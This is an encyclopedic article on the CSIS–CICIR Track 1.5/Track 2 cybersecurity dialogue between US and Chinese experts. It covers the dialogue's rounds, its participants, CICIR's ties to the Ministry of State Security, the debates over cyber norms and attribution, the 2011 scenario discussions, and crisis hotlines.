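# The CSIS–CICIR dialogue: unofficial US–China talks on cybersecurity

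## What the dialogue is and who takes part

The CSIS–CICIR dialogue is a series of closed-door meetings on cybersecurity between American and Chinese officials, scholars and technical experts. Its hosts are the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. The hosts have also called it the Sino-U.S. Cybersecurity Dialogue. The meetings began in 2009 or 2010, and the latest documented round was in November 2017.

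*Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND Corporation study (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016), traces the talks to 2009, when China proposed them as a way to counter growing American complaints about Chinese cyber espionage. The two governments did not open formal negotiations on cyberspace until 2013, and China broke them off the next year. The think-tank meetings were therefore one of the few places where officials from both sides discussed the subject at length for most of the period before September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on commercial cyber espionage. It is hard to determine whether the meetings helped bring about that agreement.

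### Track 1.5 or Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics and former officials, and Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private experts. Sulmeyer and Chang (2017), American participants who had just returned from the tenth round, describe the dialogue as Track 1.5 in *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace*. But CSIS's biographical page, *James Andrew Lewis*, describes "a long-running track 2 dialogue" with CICIR.

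The dialogue can reasonably be called either Track 1.5 or Track 2. Serving officials attend, which makes the meetings Track 1.5 by the usual definition, but think tanks host them and no participant speaks for a government. *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), a participant's account published by the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that the Chinese speakers were not official representatives and differed among themselves. Harold and colleagues head their account "Track Two" but concede that "Track 1.5" may be more accurate, because the number of officials grew over time on both sides. The labels are also used inconsistently for CICIR's parallel series with Europeans, the Sino-European Cyber Dialogue. Its co-host, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), called that series track 1.5 in 2019 and track 2 in its notice of the 2021 meeting.

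CSIS coordinated the sessions with the State and Defense departments. James Lewis of CSIS, who organised the American side, told the Guardian in a story that also ran as Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) that officials "start out as observers and become participants", and that they can speak more freely because two think tanks are in charge. An official can try out a position, or hear one, without committing a ministry to it, but nothing agreed in the talks is binding. Harold and colleagues think informal talks suit problems that need slow technical work, such as how to check whether a country is keeping a promise about its conduct online, but they also argue that this work has to return to Track 1 before it can have a lasting effect.

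### The rounds

The hosts have given two starting dates for the dialogue. CSIS (2011), in its notice of the fourth meeting, put the launch in 2010. A 2012 joint statement by CSIS and CICIR, quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, refers to six formal meetings since 2009, as well as several informal discussions. The 2009 date is better supported. Harold and colleagues place the first session in Washington in December 2009 and say the meetings then alternated regularly between Beijing in spring or summer and Washington in early winter. The fourth meeting was in Beijing at the end of May 2011, and counting back from it at that pace also gives a first meeting in Washington in late 2009.

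The same arithmetic helps identify rounds that nobody numbered. The Guardian story mentions a Washington session in December 2011, which should be the fifth. *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, by Adam Segal, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a meeting in China. Lemos (2012), in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*, dates that meeting to June 2012, which matches the sixth. Segal attended the November 2017 round, and Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, calls it the second meeting of that year.

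| Round | Date | Place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2009 | Washington | Harold and colleagues |
| 2 and 3 | Probably mid-2010 and winter 2010–11 | Probably Beijing, then Washington | Inferred from the alternation |
| 4 | 30–31 May 2011 | Beijing | CSIS |
| 5 | December 2011 | Washington | Mail & Guardian; number inferred |
| 6 | June 2012 | China | Segal and Lemos; number inferred |
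| 7 | Probably winter 2012–13 | Probably Washington | Inferred from the alternation |
| 8 | May 2013 | Probably Beijing | Harold and colleagues; place inferred |
| 9 | February 2015 | Washington | Harold and colleagues |
| 10 | Second week of January 2017 | Beijing | CFR and Sulmeyer and Chang |
| 11 | November 2017 | Not stated | Segal; number inferred |

The table has two long gaps. After May 2013 the dialogue stopped for 21 months, a pause that Harold and colleagues connect with the official talks. Washington and Beijing set up a Track 1 Cyber Working Group in 2013, but China walked out in May 2014, when the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for hacking American companies and a trade union. The think-tank meetings resumed nine months later. Both rounds in 2017, however, took place while the governments had cybersecurity talks of their own,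 so the dialogue was not just a substitute for official diplomacy when that failed.

The other gap in the documented rounds runs from February 2015, seven months before the Obama–Xi agreement, to January 2017.

No published account of a round after November 2017 has surfaced. This is weaker evidence that the talks ended than it would be for a public conference, since private meetings can continue without being reported. In October 2026 CSIS still stated on its page about Lewis that he "leads" the dialogue, but the tense used in biographies is not a reliable sign of whether the talks are continuing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2014), an advisory body to Congress, posted a biography during the first long gap stating that he had "led" the talks, and they resumed a year later. A faint hint that the series had lapsed comes from 2021, when HCSS described the ninth Sino-European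 meeting as a milestone for the world's longest-running track 2 format on cyber policy. CSIS and CICIR had reached their ninth round six years earlier, so the description makes sense only if HCSS thought the American series had ended, did not count it as Track 2, or did not check.

### Who attends

According to CSIS, the American participants in the May 2011 meeting were academic and technical experts and representatives of the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. CSIS listed the Chinese participants as coming from CICIR, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (which oversees telecommunications) and the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police). A year later, Segal told Lemos that the Chinese delegation was "fairly large", which he took as a sign that Beijing felt increasingly vulnerable.

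Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked in the Defense Department, and Amy Chang, who had worked in Congress, attended the tenth round in January 2017 with a small group of academics and government representatives. They met representatives of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, of the foreign and defence ministries, and of the national Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles technical incidents. A handful of independent researchers also attended. Sulmeyer and Chang say that China's security services were present "via think tank links", presumably a reference to CICIR. Sulmeyer, who attended as a private expert, has since served as assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy.

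These lists name ministries but almost never people. When the Guardian asked in 2012 which officials had taken part, the State Department refused to discuss the sessions and the Pentagon declined to comment. No participant's published account names a Chinese speaker. The most serious omission is rank, because a list would show both a director-general, who can take an American argument to a minister, and a desk officer, who probably cannot, as "Ministry of Foreign Affairs".

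Lewis is the exception to the anonymity. He served in the State and Commerce departments before joining CSIS, and his government work included political-military and intelligence issues. During the dialogue's busiest years, while he was its American organiser, he was also rapporteur for the 2010 and 2013 United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (UN GGE), which negotiated texts on how states should behave in cyberspace. A rapporteur helps a committee draft its report. Ideas from the private meetings could therefore have reached formal diplomacy through him, but this overlap does not prove that any did.

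### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

The fullest public description of CICIR's position is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence office that analysed foreign media and other public material. Aftergood (2011) explains in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* that the Obama administration withheld such analyses even when they were unclassified, and that this one reached the public through an unauthorised disclosure.

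The profile relies entirely on media sources of uneven quality. Its strongest evidence is a January 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the MSS. The Open Source Center treated this as a rare lapse, since Chinese media hardly ever mention the connection. On its own website, CICIR did not mention the ministry, but said that it had about 380 staff, sent its research to "relevant government departments" and took government commissions. The center also surveyed CICIR's main Chinese-language journal from June 2009 to December 2010 and found that 53 percent of the articles on foreign subjects concerned the United States.

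Much of the rest comes from press reports, which the center passed on with warnings. The Hong Kong monthly *Cheng Ming*, which the center considered prone to sensationalism, claimed that CICIR was the Eighth Bureau of the MSS. A rival magazine agreed that CICIR did analysis for the ministry but disputed the bureau number. Some later writers on Chinese intelligence call it the Eleventh Bureau. David Shambaugh, a scholar at George Washington University, wrote that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills, but that CICIR reported to and mainly served the Communist Party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the top party body on foreign policy. Hong Kong newspapers reported that Geng Huichang, Minister of State Security from 2007, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993. The center looked for other senior people who had worked at both CICIR and the ministry and found none. A Paris newsletter's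 story about CICIR researchers gathering political information in Ukraine is weaker still, because the profile dates the trip to October 2007 but the newsletter's report of it to the previous March.

The institute's affiliation with the ministry is therefore well established, though its exact place there is uncertain. American officials had good reason to know whom they were meeting. The profile is dated 25 August 2011, three months after the fourth round, and the Washington session went ahead that December.

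CICIR's tie to the intelligence ministry can be seen as the main reason to hold the talks with it. Because the institute writes for the ministry and the party leadership, it can pass American arguments to readers whom a university department would struggle to reach. It can also bring soldiers and police officials to the talks. Foreign governments used CICIR in this way on many subjects. The Open Source Center's list of visitors for late 2010 and early 2011 includes the US ambassador, Jon Huntsman, and former president Jimmy Carter. In December 2010 David Gompert, who had recently been acting US Director of National Intelligence, and Phillip Saunders of the National Defense University talked with CICIR's president about strategic relations, space and cybersecurity.

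A more suspicious view is that Americans who explain how their government would react to a cyberattack are giving China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) information it would otherwise have to work to get. Regular contact also gives CICIR a chance to shape what influential American experts believe about Chinese intentions. These concerns are inferred from CICIR's ties to the MSS, and no public evidence shows the MSS using a particular session for either purpose.

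Both views can be right, and the Americans, like the Chinese, came to collect information and to persuade. According to the Guardian, the format also gave people from US intelligence agencies a chance for informal contact. Lewis told the paper that he wanted a clear understanding of each side's position and "ways to change their behaviour". Given CICIR's ties, it is sensible to treat a reassuring Chinese remark as something the speaker may have wanted Washington to hear, and then to look for conduct that supports it.

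### What the off-the-record rule does to the evidence

Participants give up the right to publicise the details "in exchange for candor," Sulmeyer and Chang write. Sulmeyer, Chang and Segal still published general impressions within days of the meetings they attended, without attributing remarks to named people or organisations. Most of what outsiders know comes from such short pieces, Lewis's interviews and the RAND study.

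Apart from the 2012 joint statement, the published accounts are American, so readers get Chinese views only as the other delegation reported them. "The Chinese said" may refer to a PLA officer repeating policy or a researcher thinking aloud, and the difference matters a good deal when the subject is what China would do in a crisis. The writers also chose what to leave out, which probably included the most sensitive exchanges.

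A few parts of the record can be cross-checked. Two separate accounts of the January 2017 round agree on the main points: the Chinese side doubted that the United States could reliably trace the hacking of the Democratic National Committee to Russia, objected to American sanctions as unilateral, and took some pleasure in Washington's discomfort. This agreement is a reason to trust their descriptions of the mood. Press reports need more care. The Guardian dated the 2011 Beijing session to June, while CSIS dates it to 30–31 May. The Guardian also called the sessions "war games", but according to the CFR account this is inaccurate because participants only talked through how they would respond.

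### Other unofficial talks

A similar US–China dialogue is more open than the CSIS–CICIR talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, has run a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy since March 2019, when ten participants from each country met in Washington. They drew up a consensus agreement, which the National Committee reports both governments received. The eighth meeting took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, with the China-U.S. Green Fund as co-host. The discussions were off the record, but the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains an agreed text and lists the members of both delegations. The delegates were former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry. The difference in openness is probably due in large part to the CSIS–CICIR format, which was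 designed to include serving officials, who have more to lose from being named in print.

In 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center worked with a different Chinese partner, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals* describes their working group's second meeting, held that April, where General Hao Yeli and her Chinese colleagues worked through a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure. University money paid for the project. Voo (2019) announced in *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group* that the Harvard team would next design a joint framework for stability in cyberspace, beginning with the spread of malware. This was a narrower task than any CSIS and CICIR had set themselves.

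## Norms: what states may do in cyberspace

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. It usually has no legal force, so a government that breaks one may lose trust or face retaliation without necessarily breaking the law. A treaty, by contrast, binds the countries that ratify it. Existing international law, such as the United Nations Charter's limits on the use of force, also binds states, though governments disagree about how rules written for armies apply to computer networks. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Under one of them, reproduced in MIT's *Cyber Norm Codes v02*, states "should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm" the systems of other countries' computer emergency response teams.

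James Lewis made an American case in a speech at CICIR on 13 May 2010. He argued that there was no cyber war, that five areas were open to cooperation, and that sovereignty includes responsibility for what flows out of a country. On this view, Beijing would have to act against hackers working from China even if it had not sent them. According to Harold and colleagues, Chinese participants stressed sovereignty throughout the talks, but mainly as a right to run their own networks. Chinese officials often answered demands to act against hackers by saying that they could not police 600 million internet users. That is a fair point about freelance hackers, but as Harold and colleagues remark, it would hardly excuse the PLA's own employees.

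The UN norms of 2015 include a weaker form of Lewis's idea. Under these norms, states should respond, with "due regard for sovereignty", to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity that comes from their territory and threatens another country's critical infrastructure. According to Segal's *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022), the duty to assist was one of four norms that Washington promoted and China accepted that year. American diplomats were pressing for it at the UN, so the think-tank talks may have had little to do with China's consent.

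### The 2012 joint statement

CSIS and CICIR came closest to an agreed text in a joint statement dated 16 June 2012, after their sixth round. The institutes released it publicly, and CICIR posted it on its website. *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* (Austin and Gady 2012), a paper for the EastWest Institute, quotes it at greater length than other accounts do. Rosenzweig reproduces part of the introduction and mentions two lists, "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas", while Lemos gave a short press account. None of the three reproduces the lists, so anyone relying on these accounts has to infer which list some items belonged to.

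The two institutes said they aimed to reduce misperceptions, make each country's legal authorities and approach clearer to the other, and find areas for cooperation, including norms. They also said their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". The passages these writers quote contain no example of this, and some are evidence against it. For instance, both sides saw the benefits of working together on cybercrime, but the police bodies responsible met infrequently and did not always answer requests for help, which the institutes blamed on procedure as much as politics.

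The two sides' most useful agreement was that the threshold for calling a cyber operation an act of war "should be high", because not everything bad that happens online is an attack or a use of force. This fits Lewis's 2010 argument but does not settle where the threshold lies, and they agreed that the meaning of "attack" needed clarifying. They also found that each government feared the other might tamper with equipment or software in its supply chain before delivery. They wanted formal talks to take this up as a priority.

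On rules for state behaviour, the two delegations made different proposals, which Austin and Gady record:

| Subject | Ideas from CICIR participants | Response or proposal from CSIS participants |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Pledges not to use cyber warfare or develop cyber weapons | Apply the existing laws of armed conflict; add transparency and steps to reduce risk |
| Civilians | Civilian sanctuaries and a ban on attacking purely civilian targets | Existing law already requires proportionate responses and care in choosing targets |
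| Running the internet | Respect for each country's right to manage its networks; an international body to distribute internet resources fairly | None quoted |
| Finding and stopping attackers | A UN body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and decide who was responsible | State responsibility for what residents do online; membership of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime |

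The Chinese proposals called for new rules and institutions, while the American ones relied mostly on existing ones. Each side's proposals also served its own interests. A ban on cyber weapons would have restricted the United States more, as the stronger military power, and Austin and Gady describe an American worry that China would use new conventions to limit US military options. The Budapest Convention and a duty on states to control their residents would have put more pressure on China, which Washington accused of harbouring hackers.

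A weapons ban also faced practical objections. Harold and colleagues report that Chinese participants themselves asked what a cyberweapon was, and whether investigators could have some equivalent of the chemical markers that identify the source of explosives. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, wrote in *Cyber Standoff* (2012) that both countries would always keep cyberattack tools in reserve for a war with each other. He saw more promise in stopping criminals or terrorists in one country from attacking the other.

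Proposals by CICIR participants did not necessarily reflect Chinese policy. One participant raised a "no-first-use" agreement, under which the major powers would promise not to launch cyberattacks first, and cited an American article on the subject. A Chinese military source later told Austin and Gady that China would not officially endorse such an agreement.

### Cybersecurity and information security

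The main disagreement was about what needed securing. American officials used "cybersecurity" chiefly to mean protecting computers, communications and other networks. China preferred "information security". In an analysis quoted by Lemos, Segal explained that this term also covers the threat that a free flow of information can pose to an authoritarian government. A foreign website that criticises the Communist Party is protected speech in the American view but can be a security problem under the broader Chinese term. A promise to respect information security could therefore become a promise to help with censorship.

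China and Russia, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed the International Code of Conduct for Information Security at the UN in September 2011. According to Segal, states that signed up would agree not to use networks for hostile acts or aggression, and not to "proliferate information weapons". The United States was reluctant because it considered existing international arrangements adequate. Lemos gives two further reasons: the Code would weaken America's dominant position in managing the internet, and it would bring censorship into discussions of network security.

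At the June 2012 meeting, the Chinese participants complained about this silence. The Obama administration had promised in its *International Strategy for Cyberspace* of May 2011 to develop norms with other countries. The Chinese participants said that China had then suggested some, without insisting that these suited everyone, and had heard nothing back. Segal summarized their complaint as "Isn't there anything in the International Code that you like?" He found them more direct and aggrieved about the Code than about Stuxnet, the malicious program used against Iran's nuclear facilities, although the New York Times had just reported on the American role in it.

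The complaint had some merit. Washington could have rejected the parts of the Code that touched on speech and still discussed restraint in attacking networks, a subject on which the two governments accepted common norms three years later. But negotiating over the Code's text would have made it the starting point, and American diplomats would then have had to argue for removing each information-security provision.

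Chinese complaints about American "hegemony" also had a practical side. According to Harold and colleagues, Chinese participants told their American counterparts that China's credit-card and airline reservation systems were housed in the United States and that its offices depended on Microsoft. They recalled a 2008 Microsoft upgrade that turned many Chinese screens dark, and a 2012 case in which the company persuaded an American court to shut down a Chinese website. Some of their fears came from mistakenly treating the fact that the organizations running domains such as .com were in the United States as proof of government control.

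Online content became less of an obstacle for a time. Over the nine rounds to February 2015, Chinese participants grew less worried about whether their society could cope with the internet, and they rarely answered American complaints about hacking by raising American support for dissident material. Harold and colleagues otherwise found more continuity than change. The 2016 US election then gave the Chinese side a new argument for controlling content.

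### Attribution and the 2016 election

A norm is hard to enforce if nobody can agree on who broke it. At the tenth round, in January 2017, the example was Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee. According to the CFR account, the hacking was not on the official agenda but came up repeatedly.

Sulmeyer and Chang were surprised by how often their Chinese colleagues said that attribution was nearly impossible. These colleagues also maintained that only the United States could do it, and asked Washington to share its technology. The two claims conflict if taken literally, but make more sense as a complaint that China could not check American findings for itself. In their article, the two Americans replied that governments and private companies can now trace many intrusions, and that the real question is whether a government will publicly name the culprit.

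The CFR account gives more weight to the Chinese doubts, but also to the possible motive for raising them. The Chinese were unimpressed by the technical detail in GRIZZLY STEPPE, the FBI and Department of Homeland Security report on the Russian operation, as were many security specialists. But Beijing, often accused of hacking, also had an interest in casting doubt on any American attribution. Publishing stronger evidence can reveal technical methods, and Segal notes that fear of doing so had once made Washington hesitate to accuse China publicly.

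Harold and colleagues' interviews with Chinese experts in May 2015 suggest that unequal ability to trace attacks mattered a good deal. The RAND researchers suggested a mutual promise not to attack, or even spy on, each other's critical infrastructure. The Chinese experts were quite receptive until the conversation turned to attribution. The Americans expected to catch China cheating, but the Chinese did not expect to catch the United States, so the promise would in practice have constrained only China. This imbalance also helps explain why a CICIR participant wanted a UN investigative body in 2012, and why some Chinese participants in 2017 were interested in the RAND team's idea of a neutral third party to judge attribution. Neither would have been much use if their objection had been that nobody can ever trace an attack.

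Non-interference, the principle that outside powers must stay out of a country's internal affairs, was harder for the Chinese side to apply. Sulmeyer and Chang describe it as the absolute principle behind Chinese condemnations of malicious activity. Hacking a political party to influence an election would seem to clearly violate it. Yet the Chinese participants neither endorsed the operation nor accepted that Russia was behind it. Some accused the United States of hypocrisy, saying it was now suffering what it had done to others, but this left open whether Russia had broken the rule.

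The Chinese participants objected more clearly to unilateral sanctions. According to Sulmeyer and Chang, they wanted states to settle such disputes bilaterally or multilaterally. The Americans pressed them on what should happen if, for example, an international body ruled against a state's sovereignty. The Chinese had trouble with such cases and implicitly conceded that a state, including China, might act alone if it had the means.

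In the CFR account, some Chinese participants criticised the same sanctions as too weak. They said the response was late and out of proportion to the offence, and one asked why Washington had only expelled a few diplomats and imposed some sanctions if democracy itself was under threat. A participant could consider the sanctions both illegitimate and too weak, but the two criticisms may also reflect the differences within the Chinese group that the account mentions. Sulmeyer and Chang, who write mostly of "the Chinese", make the delegation sound more united.

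Harold and colleagues offer a broader explanation for such clashes. In their simplified model, Americans see norms as neutral rules that need enforcing, while the Chinese see them as reflecting who holds power. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, Washington wanted a punishment that would warn every other state. China was reluctant to act, partly because the hack was a small matter in its relations with a difficult neighbour. The model fits the argument over sanctions fairly well, but fits less well with China's requests for UN investigators and treaties, since these are also rules.

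The two accounts of January 2017 also differ on "fake news". Sulmeyer and Chang heard it cited to justify Chinese regulation of the internet. According to the CFR account, some Chinese participants also seemed to think that the United States might now bring influence operations into its talks on norms, or at least soften its criticism of Chinese censorship. That would have moved the American position towards information security.

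### After the UN experts failed to agree

The UN GGE had made progress on law by leaving much unsaid. In 2013 its fifteen members, including China and the United States, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. Segal writes that American officials took this to include the laws of armed conflict, whereas Chinese officials emphasised state authority and non-interference. China and Russia helped keep the group's 2015 report from mentioning Article 51 of the Charter, which covers self-defence against an armed attack. The group also stated in that report that accusations against states "should be substantiated", in response to Chinese and Russian unease about Washington's public naming of hackers.

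In June 2017 the next group failed to produce a report because its members could not agree on self-defence or on countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may take in response. Cuba publicly objected that such language would militarise cyberspace, a view that China and Russia shared. The United States answered that states should discuss how they understand these rights and obligations, because the law already applies. The laws of armed conflict also protect civilians, so China's reluctance to discuss them is hard to reconcile with the civilian sanctuaries that a CICIR participant had proposed in 2012.

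When the dialogue met that November, the Chinese speakers wanted the UN process to continue. One said the failed group had reached "90 or even 95 percent" agreement. According to Segal, they suggested a General Assembly resolution on what the group had achieved so far, a UN forum open to more countries, another GGE, or a counterpart to the UN committee on outer space, whose work led to the Outer Space Treaty. He thought the US government would accept only another GGE. He considered an open forum unworkable because the group had failed after growing from 20 to 25 members, and the US government considered a cyber treaty neither desirable nor feasible.

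The two sides argued more sharply over the American alternative to the UN process. Thomas Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, had announced in June that the United States would work with "smaller groups of likeminded partners" to call out bad behaviour and penalise adversaries. A Chinese representative said that other processes could run alongside the UN but should not replace it, and warned that words like "likeminded" would deepen divisions. China had reason to worry, since such a group was likely to target it. But a coalition can act on a norm its members already accept without needing a UN consensus, which any large country can block.

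Segal's doubts about an open forum proved too pessimistic. The General Assembly approved both a new GGE, which the United States proposed, and an Open-Ended Working Group, which Russia proposed. The working group's members agreed on a report that reaffirmed the 2015 norms, in part because it left out the laws that protect civilians in war.

By February 2022 the governments had moved little. Segal told a congressional commission that China wanted a binding treaty and avoided detailed discussion of existing law, while the United States wanted states to explain how that law applied. A second open-ended group ended in July 2025 with agreement on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. In *UN Norms*, the London think tank RUSI still regards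 the eleven norms of 2015 as the high point of the UN negotiations. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that member states at the Mechanism's organisational session emphasised carrying out their existing commitments.

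## Crisis communication and the scenario discussions

Agreed norms help little in the first hours after a damaging cyber incident, when officials have to decide what has happened and how to respond. Suppose the power fails at an American naval port during a dispute over Taiwan, and technicians find malicious code in the control system. At first they do not know who put it there. Even if they trace it to China, they may not be able to tell whether it is the start of an attack, a warning or a spying operation that went wrong. If Beijing denies involvement, Washington has no quick way to check. The two governments have also never agreed how much damage would justify a military response, so each has to guess the other's threshold. If American leaders believe a larger attack is coming, waiting may seem riskier than striking first. Chinese leaders who had not ordered the intrusion would then see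 the strike as unprovoked.

This danger is inferred, since no cyber operation has yet led the two countries to use force against each other. After the November 2017 round, Segal similarly argued that a conflict in cyberspace could quickly become a physical one because the two countries had no clear thresholds, signalling mechanisms or methods for controlling escalation. Lyu (2019), in *Keeping China–U.S. Cyber Conflict Off the Cards*, adds that a cyber operation may do more damage than its planners intended because its consequences are hard to predict.

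Signalling had already gone badly at the June 2012 meeting. The United States had repeatedly said that the main mission of its military Cyber Command was to defend American networks. Segal reports that the Chinese participants gave at least as much weight to the command's capabilities. One Chinese analyst seemed to treat everything in American newspapers as official policy. Press reports had claimed that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton admitted to hacking al-Qaeda websites in Yemen. The State Department had actually bought advertisements, but the story still came up at the meeting as evidence of American attacks. In a crisis, a mistake like this could lead Beijing to prepare for an operation that Washington had never planned.

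Experts also disagree about whether threats of retaliation deter cyberattacks. A Chinese expert quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Cybersecurity and Sino-U.S. Relations* (2012), an account of a separate discussion, called the American policy of answering a perceived cyberattack with a military one "fundamentally flawed and dangerous". He doubted that deterrence could work in cyberspace at all. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, Vish (2026) argues that it has partly worked. The United States has said that it may use force if a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack, and she argues that this threat has largely deterred other states from attacking hospitals as ransomware gangs have. She thinks deterrence has failed against less severe operations, where no threat of war is credible.

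### The 2011 scenario discussions

The two sides discussed parts of this problem in 2011, at the Beijing round in late May and in Washington that December. In both sessions, each side said how it would respond to an imagined attack. Lewis described the sessions in the 2012 Mail & Guardian story.

In the first session, both sides had to say what they would do if a sophisticated virus such as Stuxnet hit them. Stuxnet was a sensible model for the exercise because it had disabled Iranian centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and no government had admitted to making it. In the second session, they had to say how they would react if they knew the attack had come from the other side. Lewis called both sessions "quite amazing" but said the first "went well, the second one not so well".

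The second discussion was no easier than the first, even though its scenario removed the uncertainty about who was responsible. This suggests that the uncertainty was not the main obstacle. Once the attacker was known, each delegation had to tell a possible enemy what would provoke it and how it would retaliate. An honest answer could prevent a miscalculation, but it could also show the other side how far it could go without provoking retaliation.

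The evidence for this reading is thin. It rests on one remark by Lewis, the American organiser, and neither side has published its answers. Lewis said the Chinese sent knowledgeable people who deeply distrusted the United States and justified their conduct by citing China's history of humiliation by foreign powers. He also thought the Chinese officials who favoured cooperation were weaker than those who favoured conflict. Any of this might explain a poor second session, but he was speaking about the talks in general.

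Millman's *US and China stage cyber war simulations* describes the second scenario differently, with another country attacking both the United States and China. But Millman was summarising the Guardian's story and probably misread its phrase "the other side". The Guardian's version also fits better with Lewis's verdict that the session went less well, since facing a common enemy would have been a much friendlier exercise.

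The CFR account's objection to the term "war games" is important because players in a war game usually make decisions, see how an opponent or umpire responds, and deal with the consequences. The dialogue's participants only described their likely responses and the cooperation and communication they would expect from other states. Such a discussion can bring out a government's stated position, but it reveals much less about what officials would do under pressure and with incomplete information. Participants may also describe a tougher or calmer response than their leaders would choose.

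Even so, stated positions were useful. Lewis told the Guardian that American and Chinese forces operated close together, that there had been hostile incidents, and that "the odds of miscalculation are high".

### Hotlines and technical contact points

A hotline connects leaders or senior officials who can make decisions for their governments. A technical contact point connects specialists, such as police investigators or computer emergency response teams, who exchange details like the address of a machine sending malicious traffic. A military channel connects the defence ministries or commands that would carry out any retaliation. These channels cannot easily replace one another, because a president needs engineers to find an infected server and help shut it down, but engineers cannot promise, as a president can, that a fleet will stay in port.

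At the June 2012 meeting, the participants could not agree on how many hotlines the two countries had. Segal called the confusion worrying and said there were "at least two". The American side thought the hotlines did not work at all. Segal probably meant two links described in War on the Rocks, neither of them designed for cyber incidents: a secure telephone line between the presidents, which the governments announced in April 1998, and a defence telephone link, which they agreed in February 2008 to set up.

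Segal's main conclusion from that meeting was that the two governments needed official points of contact and crisis procedures. In the past, a government could summon the other side's ambassador and ask for an explanation. He thought this would be too slow for an attack that unfolds in hours or minutes, so the right people would have to be in place beforehand.

American officials had already tried to interest China in a hotline for cyber incidents. According to an earlier Council on Foreign Relations article, State Department officials said the Chinese were "notably lukewarm", perhaps because the idea recalled the Cold War. Segal told Lemos in August 2012 that China also faced significant domestic barriers to creating an effective channel. Installing a hotline is easier than making it work, because the person who answers must be able to find out quickly what the country's soldiers and spies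 have been doing and have permission to talk about it.

The two governments had more success with a simpler tool, an email address for reporting incidents to each other, which they set up after the 2015 agreement. Setting it up took almost nine months, and some people mocked the announcement in June 2016. At the tenth round of the dialogue, in January 2017, the Chinese side said that the channel had since handled more than 2,000 incidents. According to the CFR account, most of them involved botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit websites and security flaws in websites.

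If the traffic began in June, that is nearly 300 incidents a month, a respectable number for a channel that people had ridiculed. The figure comes only from the Chinese side and does not show how many cases the two governments resolved or how fast. The subjects were also easy, since a government can report a botnet without accusing the other of anything. The channel's record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Washington suspected the PLA of an attack, though officials who already write to each other every day would at least know whom to ask.

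The email address was part of a wider set of police arrangements. The Strategist's *Cyber wrap* (2016) reported that officials at the June 2016 cybercrime meeting also agreed to start a cybercrime hotline before September and hold a second tabletop exercise. By then, officials were working through scenarios in their own talks, five years after the think tanks had done so, but it is unknown whether they took the idea from the dialogue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) names China's minister of public security and the US departments of Justice and Homeland Security as the hosts, so police and homeland security officials led these arrangements.

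### The dispute over military talks

Participants in the November 2017 round disagreed over the absence of the armed forces. The US military wanted more chances to discuss cyberspace with the PLA and, as Segal understood it, would have accepted a "gentle agenda" in which each side explained the objectives and missions of its cyber forces without discussing particular operations or capabilities. The Chinese participants answered that making "full use" of existing platforms would be more fruitful. One such platform was the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which Presidents Trump and Xi had set up that April.

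The Chinese side would not discuss military cyber operations at the meeting itself either. Some Chinese defence analysts had written about thresholds and escalation in military journals, and the Americans asked how far these articles reflected official thinking. The Chinese replied that researchers should read only official documents, such as the white paper on China's military strategy. According to Segal, the white paper gives no guidance on thresholds or escalation.

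Segal attributed this to continuing Chinese anger over the American indictment of five PLA officers in 2014, and he urged both governments to find a way past it. The indictment probably did make PLA officers less willing to meet Americans. But it cannot be the whole reason, because China had been unenthusiastic about a cyber hotline in 2011, and in 2012 Chinese participants had answered calls for transparency with what Segal called their "habitual protest" that openness is harder for the weaker side. That protest has some logic, since a strong military can deter an opponent by showing some of its capabilities, whereas a weaker one may prefer to keep the opponent uncertain. Such ambiguity can discourage an attack in peacetime but also make a crisis more dangerous.

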